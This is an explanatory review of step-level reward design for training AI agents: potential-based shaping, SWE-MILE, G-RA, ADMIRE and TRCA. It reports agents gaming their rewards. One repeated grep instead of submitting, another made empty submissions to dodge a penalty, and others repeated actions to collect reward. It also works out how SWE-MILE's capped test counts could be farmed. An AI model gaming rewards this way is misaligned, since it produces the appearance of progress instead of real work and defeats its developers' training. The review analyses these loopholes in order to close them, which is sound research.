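If these rewards are added together, an agent that runs 15 harmless searches and never submits earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while one that makes an honest but unsuccessful attempt in five steps earns 2. The model learned to repeat the text-search command grep until it ran out of steps. Over 100 training updates, the share of runs that submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4%, while the total reward kept rising.

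### Paying for the change in progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a remedy long before these experiments. It starts from a measure of progress, Φ, which gives every state of the task a number. They call this measure a potential. A step that takes the agent from state s to state s′ then earns

payment = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. If γ is 1, the reward for progress equals the change in progress. Attaching the receipts adds 0.2 and removing them subtracts 0.2, so the agent gains nothing by going in a loop.

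The same is true of any loop, however long. Over a run of T steps, the payments add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

Every value in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values remain. If the agent returns to a state it has already visited, those two values are equal and the total is 0.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding such payments to a task's ordinary reward doesn't change which policies are best. The proof needs three conditions:

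- Φ depends only on the current state, and the state includes everything that affects what can happen next.
- The payments use the same γ as the training objective.
- Φ has the same value at the end of every run, normally 0. If γ is 1, every run must also end eventually.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent starts at Φ = 0 and stops at Φ = 0.6. Its progress rewards total 0.6, which is its partial score divided among the steps, so a policy can still get more reward by collecting easy partial credit than by attempting the whole task. To meet the condition, the last step must subtract the 0.6. The progress rewards then total 0 for every run, finished or not, and only the ordinary reward differs between runs. The agent still learns sooner which steps made progress, because it receives each progress reward at that step.

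A developer therefore has to choose whether unfinished runs keep their rewards for progress. Letting them keep the rewards gives them partial credit, with all its weaknesses. Taking the rewards back preserves the guarantee, but then an unfinished run gains nothing overall.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy earn the most reward. But the theorem is about the best possible policy, and doesn't guarantee that a few hundred training updates will find it or that a particular measure of progress will speed up the search.

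### How SWE-MILE measures progress

In *SWE-MILE*, Cui and colleagues apply this idea to agents that fix problems in existing software. They measure two kinds of progress.

The first is file exposure, the average score across the relevant files, which are mostly those that the reference solution changes. Each file scores 0 if the agent hasn't come across it, 0.2 if its path has appeared in search results, and 1 if the agent has seen its contents. A file keeps its highest score, so opening it again doesn't raise the average.

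The second is test progress:

test progress = share repaired − 0.1 if any regression test fails − 0.5 × share broken

The flat 0.1 penalty offsets the dilution that comes from having many regression tests. With 990 of them, breaking one would otherwise lower the reward by 0.5/990, or about 0.0005. With the flat penalty, the reward drops by 0.1005, about as much as the agent gains by repairing one of ten target tests. However, the flat penalty applies only once, so an agent that has already broken one test loses only another 0.0005 for each additional test it breaks.

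Measuring test progress requires running the tests after every step that changes the code. The tests run in a second copy of the project, which receives the same changes, so the agent can keep working. This setup added about two seconds to the average run.

The combined measure is

Φ = 0.05 × file exposure + 0.2 × test progress

and each step earns the change in Φ. A step also gets a share of later payments, since a good edit often depends on an earlier search. This backward credit is 0.2 times the sum of all later payments, with each payment shrunk by a factor of 0.9 for every step in between.

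The table works through an invented run with two relevant files, ten target tests and 990 regression tests.

| Step | What the agent does | Payment | Payment plus backward credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the path of one relevant file | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| 2 | Opens the file | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| 3 | Opens the same file again | 0 | 0.021 |
| 4 | Repairs six target tests and breaks one regression test | 0.100 | 0.104 |
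| 5 | Repairs the regression test | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The important edit gets by far the most credit. Rereading the file gets slightly more than repairing the broken test, but only because it came just before the edit.

The algorithm adds each step's credit to the run's advantage for passing or failing as a whole. Suppose this run fails and one of the other 15 in its group succeeds. *SWE-MILE* uses RLOO for the outcome, so the failed run's advantage is −1/15, or −0.067. Step 4's total is about +0.037, and the other four steps stay negative. The update therefore reinforces the one edit that made most of the progress, even though the run failed. If eight of the 16 runs had succeeded, the failed run's advantage would be −0.53 and the update would discourage every step.

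On these repair tasks, *SWE-MILE* drops any group in which all the runs fail and may sample the task again later. The step rewards therefore help only with tasks that the agent can sometimes complete. If a run passes every test but reaches the limit without submitting, its final reward is reduced to the number of the step at which the tests first passed divided by the total number of steps. For example, if the tests first passed at step 50 of 200, the reward is 0.25. An agent that finishes early but keeps going until the limit therefore loses most of the reward.

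### What the payments added

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 1,952 Python tasks. The table shows the average success rate over four attempts at each test problem.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Steps per run on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| *SWE-MILE* | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |
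| *SWE-MILE* without payments for progress | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| *SWE-MILE* without file exposure | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| *SWE-MILE* without test progress | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| *SWE-MILE* without backward credit | 61.4% | 38.3% | 94.4 |

*SWE-MILE* beat GRPO by 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. It beat a version without rewards for progress by 4.4 points, which is a closer comparison because the rest of the method is the same. Test progress contributed more than file exposure. The progress rewards also kept runs short, while training on the outcome alone made them about 40% longer than the original model's.

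Cui and colleagues report each method's best result among checkpoints evaluated every five updates, which probably makes all the scores a little too high. More importantly, on repair tasks they don't compare step-by-step rewards with the same partial score given once at the end of the run. Some of the 4.4 points may therefore come from partial credit itself rather than from giving it step by step.

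### Does paying for changes prevent reward hacking?

Cui and colleagues write that rewards based on changes in Φ "naturally prevent reward hacking". They argue this from the formula and report no experiment that tests it. The rewards do work as intended against the two tricks they mention, opening the same file repeatedly and breaking a test to repair it, but the additions to the formula are less safe.

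Backward credit isn't a change in potential, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. Any idle step before a successful edit gets some credit, like step 3 in the example. In practice this doesn't seem to have encouraged idling, since runs became longer when Cui and colleagues removed backward credit.

The bigger weakness is in the version for building whole repositories, where Φ is the number of tests passed. To keep single steps from dominating, *SWE-MILE* counts a loss of at most six tests and a gain of at most three per step. Rewards then no longer cancel when the agent returns to an earlier state. For example, an agent that breaks nine working tests in one edit and repairs them three at a time loses credit for six tests and gains credit for nine, so it earns a net reward for ending where it started.

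| Edit | Actual change in tests passed | Change that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Break nine tests | −9 | −6 |
| Repair three | +3 | +3 |
| Repair three more | +3 | +3 |
| Repair the last three | +3 | +3 |
| Total | 0 | +3 |

The program is back where it started, but the agent has earned credit for three tests. Breaking 30 tests and repairing them in ten edits would earn credit for 24. These figures are calculated from the published formula, and Cui and colleagues don't report any agent doing this.

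Two features of *SWE-MILE* make the trick harder to learn. First, consecutive edits to the same set of files can share one measurement, in which case the loop earns nothing. Second, the algorithm reinforces each step according to its own credit, rather than the loop as a whole. The breaking edit counts as −6, and backward credit from later repairs can return at most 0.2 × 9 × 3 = 5.4, however many follow, so the breaking edit's step credit stays negative.

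The repairs can still earn full credit if they are made in small pieces, though, so a policy could learn to split them up. The cap also rewards splitting up honest work. An edit that makes 30 tests pass earns no more than one that makes three pass, while ten edits that each make three more pass earn ten times as much. Carrying the uncounted part of a change over to later steps would make gains and losses cancel again without letting any single step dominate.

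### Paying only if the run ends well

A simpler defence against farming is to make step rewards depend on how the run ends. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to train a judge rather than a task agent. The judge compares two long answers and can search for evidence before picking the better one. A suitable search earns reward only if the final choice is right.

Hu and colleagues also trained versions of the model with other rewards. When searches earned reward regardless of the final choice, the model searched far too much. When searches earned no reward, it avoided searching and guessed. Gating the search reward on a correct final choice avoided both problems, but a run that ends with a wrong choice gets no credit for finding good evidence.

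Sun and colleagues used a lower gate, called G-RA, which counts step rewards as soon as the agent submits a patch that changes something, even if the patch fails the tests. This stopped the endless searching. After 75 updates, the agent submitted in 93.8% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified, up from 47.6% before reinforcement learning.

However, the agent had changed the code in only 22.4% of the runs. In about 71% it made an empty submission, which carries a penalty of 1 point instead of the 2 for never submitting. The model solved 0.2% of the problems both before and after training. So the gate stopped one exploit, but the model mostly learned to avoid the largest penalty. Sun and colleagues also tried opening the gate only for patches that passed the tests, but the submission rate then improved more slowly than when any submission opened it.

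Their model had only 3 billion parameters, and the tasks were probably too hard for it. Cui and colleagues later used G-RA's step rewards to train their own stronger model, which solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as with GRPO. A gate can keep an agent from accumulating rewards just for well-formed tool calls, but such calls are weak evidence that the code is getting better.

### Different rewards for successful and failed runs

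*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADMIRE, a method for training agents to use phone apps. A language model extracts a list of milestones from a successful run and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. A step counts as reaching the next milestone if a description of the action is similar enough in meaning to the milestone's text.

What a step earns depends on the outcome of the run:

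- In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward.
- In a failed run that reached k of K milestones, every step earns k/K, and the steps that reached a milestone earn a bonus.

The first rule directs credit to the decisive steps of a successful run, which already gets a reward. The second keeps failed runs from all getting the same reward. Removing the k/K reward hurt results more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tried.

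That reward also goes to steps that achieve nothing. If an agent reaches three of five milestones and then taps the same button until it runs out of steps, every tap gets a reward of 0.6. A longer failed run contributes more such steps to the update. Because the method compares descriptions of actions, it can credit a tap on "Save" even if the app didn't save anything.

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ADMIRE succeeded on 44.0% of tasks, compared with 39.7% when the reward depended only on the outcome. The advantage was largest on the hard tasks, at 19.0% against 9.5%, but that is a difference of four tasks against two, out of 21.

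ADMIRE can't help with a task that the agent has never completed, because it has no successful run from which to take milestones.

### Rules for single steps

Zhang and colleagues designed *TRCA* for that situation. Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark. Five describe useful new information, five describe invalid or pointless actions, and five describe completed parts of the task. A program then applies the rules to every step, so training needs no judge.

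Each step's reward has two parts. One, weighted 0.2, counts all the rules that the step triggers, with a minus sign for invalid actions. The other, weighted 0.8, counts only the useful conditions that the run has met for the first time. Meeting an old condition five more times therefore earns as much reward as meeting a new one. The rules against pointless actions may apply to some of this repetition.

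Dropping the repeatable part altogether would close the loophole, but it lowered the success rate from 92.0% to 88.3% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the repeatable part helps because it gives feedback on more of the steps.

The first-time part has a different weakness, because an agent that meets a condition and then undoes the work keeps the reward. *PartHackBench* exploited the same flaw in scorers that credit the best state a run reached.

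If no run in a group succeeds, *TRCA* sets the outcome advantage to 0 and the policy learns from the step rewards alone. This seems to work well on fairly simple tasks. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, *TRCA* beat GRPO by 92.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and by 78.4% to 71.4% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Another step-level method, GraphGPO, came closest, with 91.7% and 75.5%, so *TRCA*'s lead over it is small. In both environments, a program can easily detect from the feedback whether an action achieved something. This is harder in a large software project.

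### What a run that never finishes earns

Suppose an agent reaches three of five equal milestones, then repeats one harmless action until its time runs out. The table shows the reward this run would get under each scheme, before any scaling or comparison with other runs.

| Scheme | For the three milestones | For the repeated action |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus per milestone | 0.2 each | 0.2 each time, if it reaches a milestone again |
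| Change in progress, kept at the end | 0.6 in total | Nothing |
| Change in progress, taken back at the end | 0 in total | Nothing |
| *SWE-MILE* | The change in Φ, if another run in the group succeeds | Nothing |
| ADMIRE | 0.6 for every step, plus a bonus at each milestone | 0.6 each time |
| *OPENREWARD* | Nothing | Nothing |
| G-RA | Nothing, and −2 for not submitting | Nothing |
| *TRCA* | Full credit for each new condition | A fifth as much, if it meets a condition again |

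For an agent that already completes some of its tasks, rewarding changes in test results looks like the best of these options. It ties the reward to real changes in the product, and *SWE-MILE*'s ablations show that those changes account for most of the benefit. An agent that never succeeds needs something like *TRCA*'s rules to get started. In that case, the developer should read some of the longest failed runs, where farming is easiest to spot.
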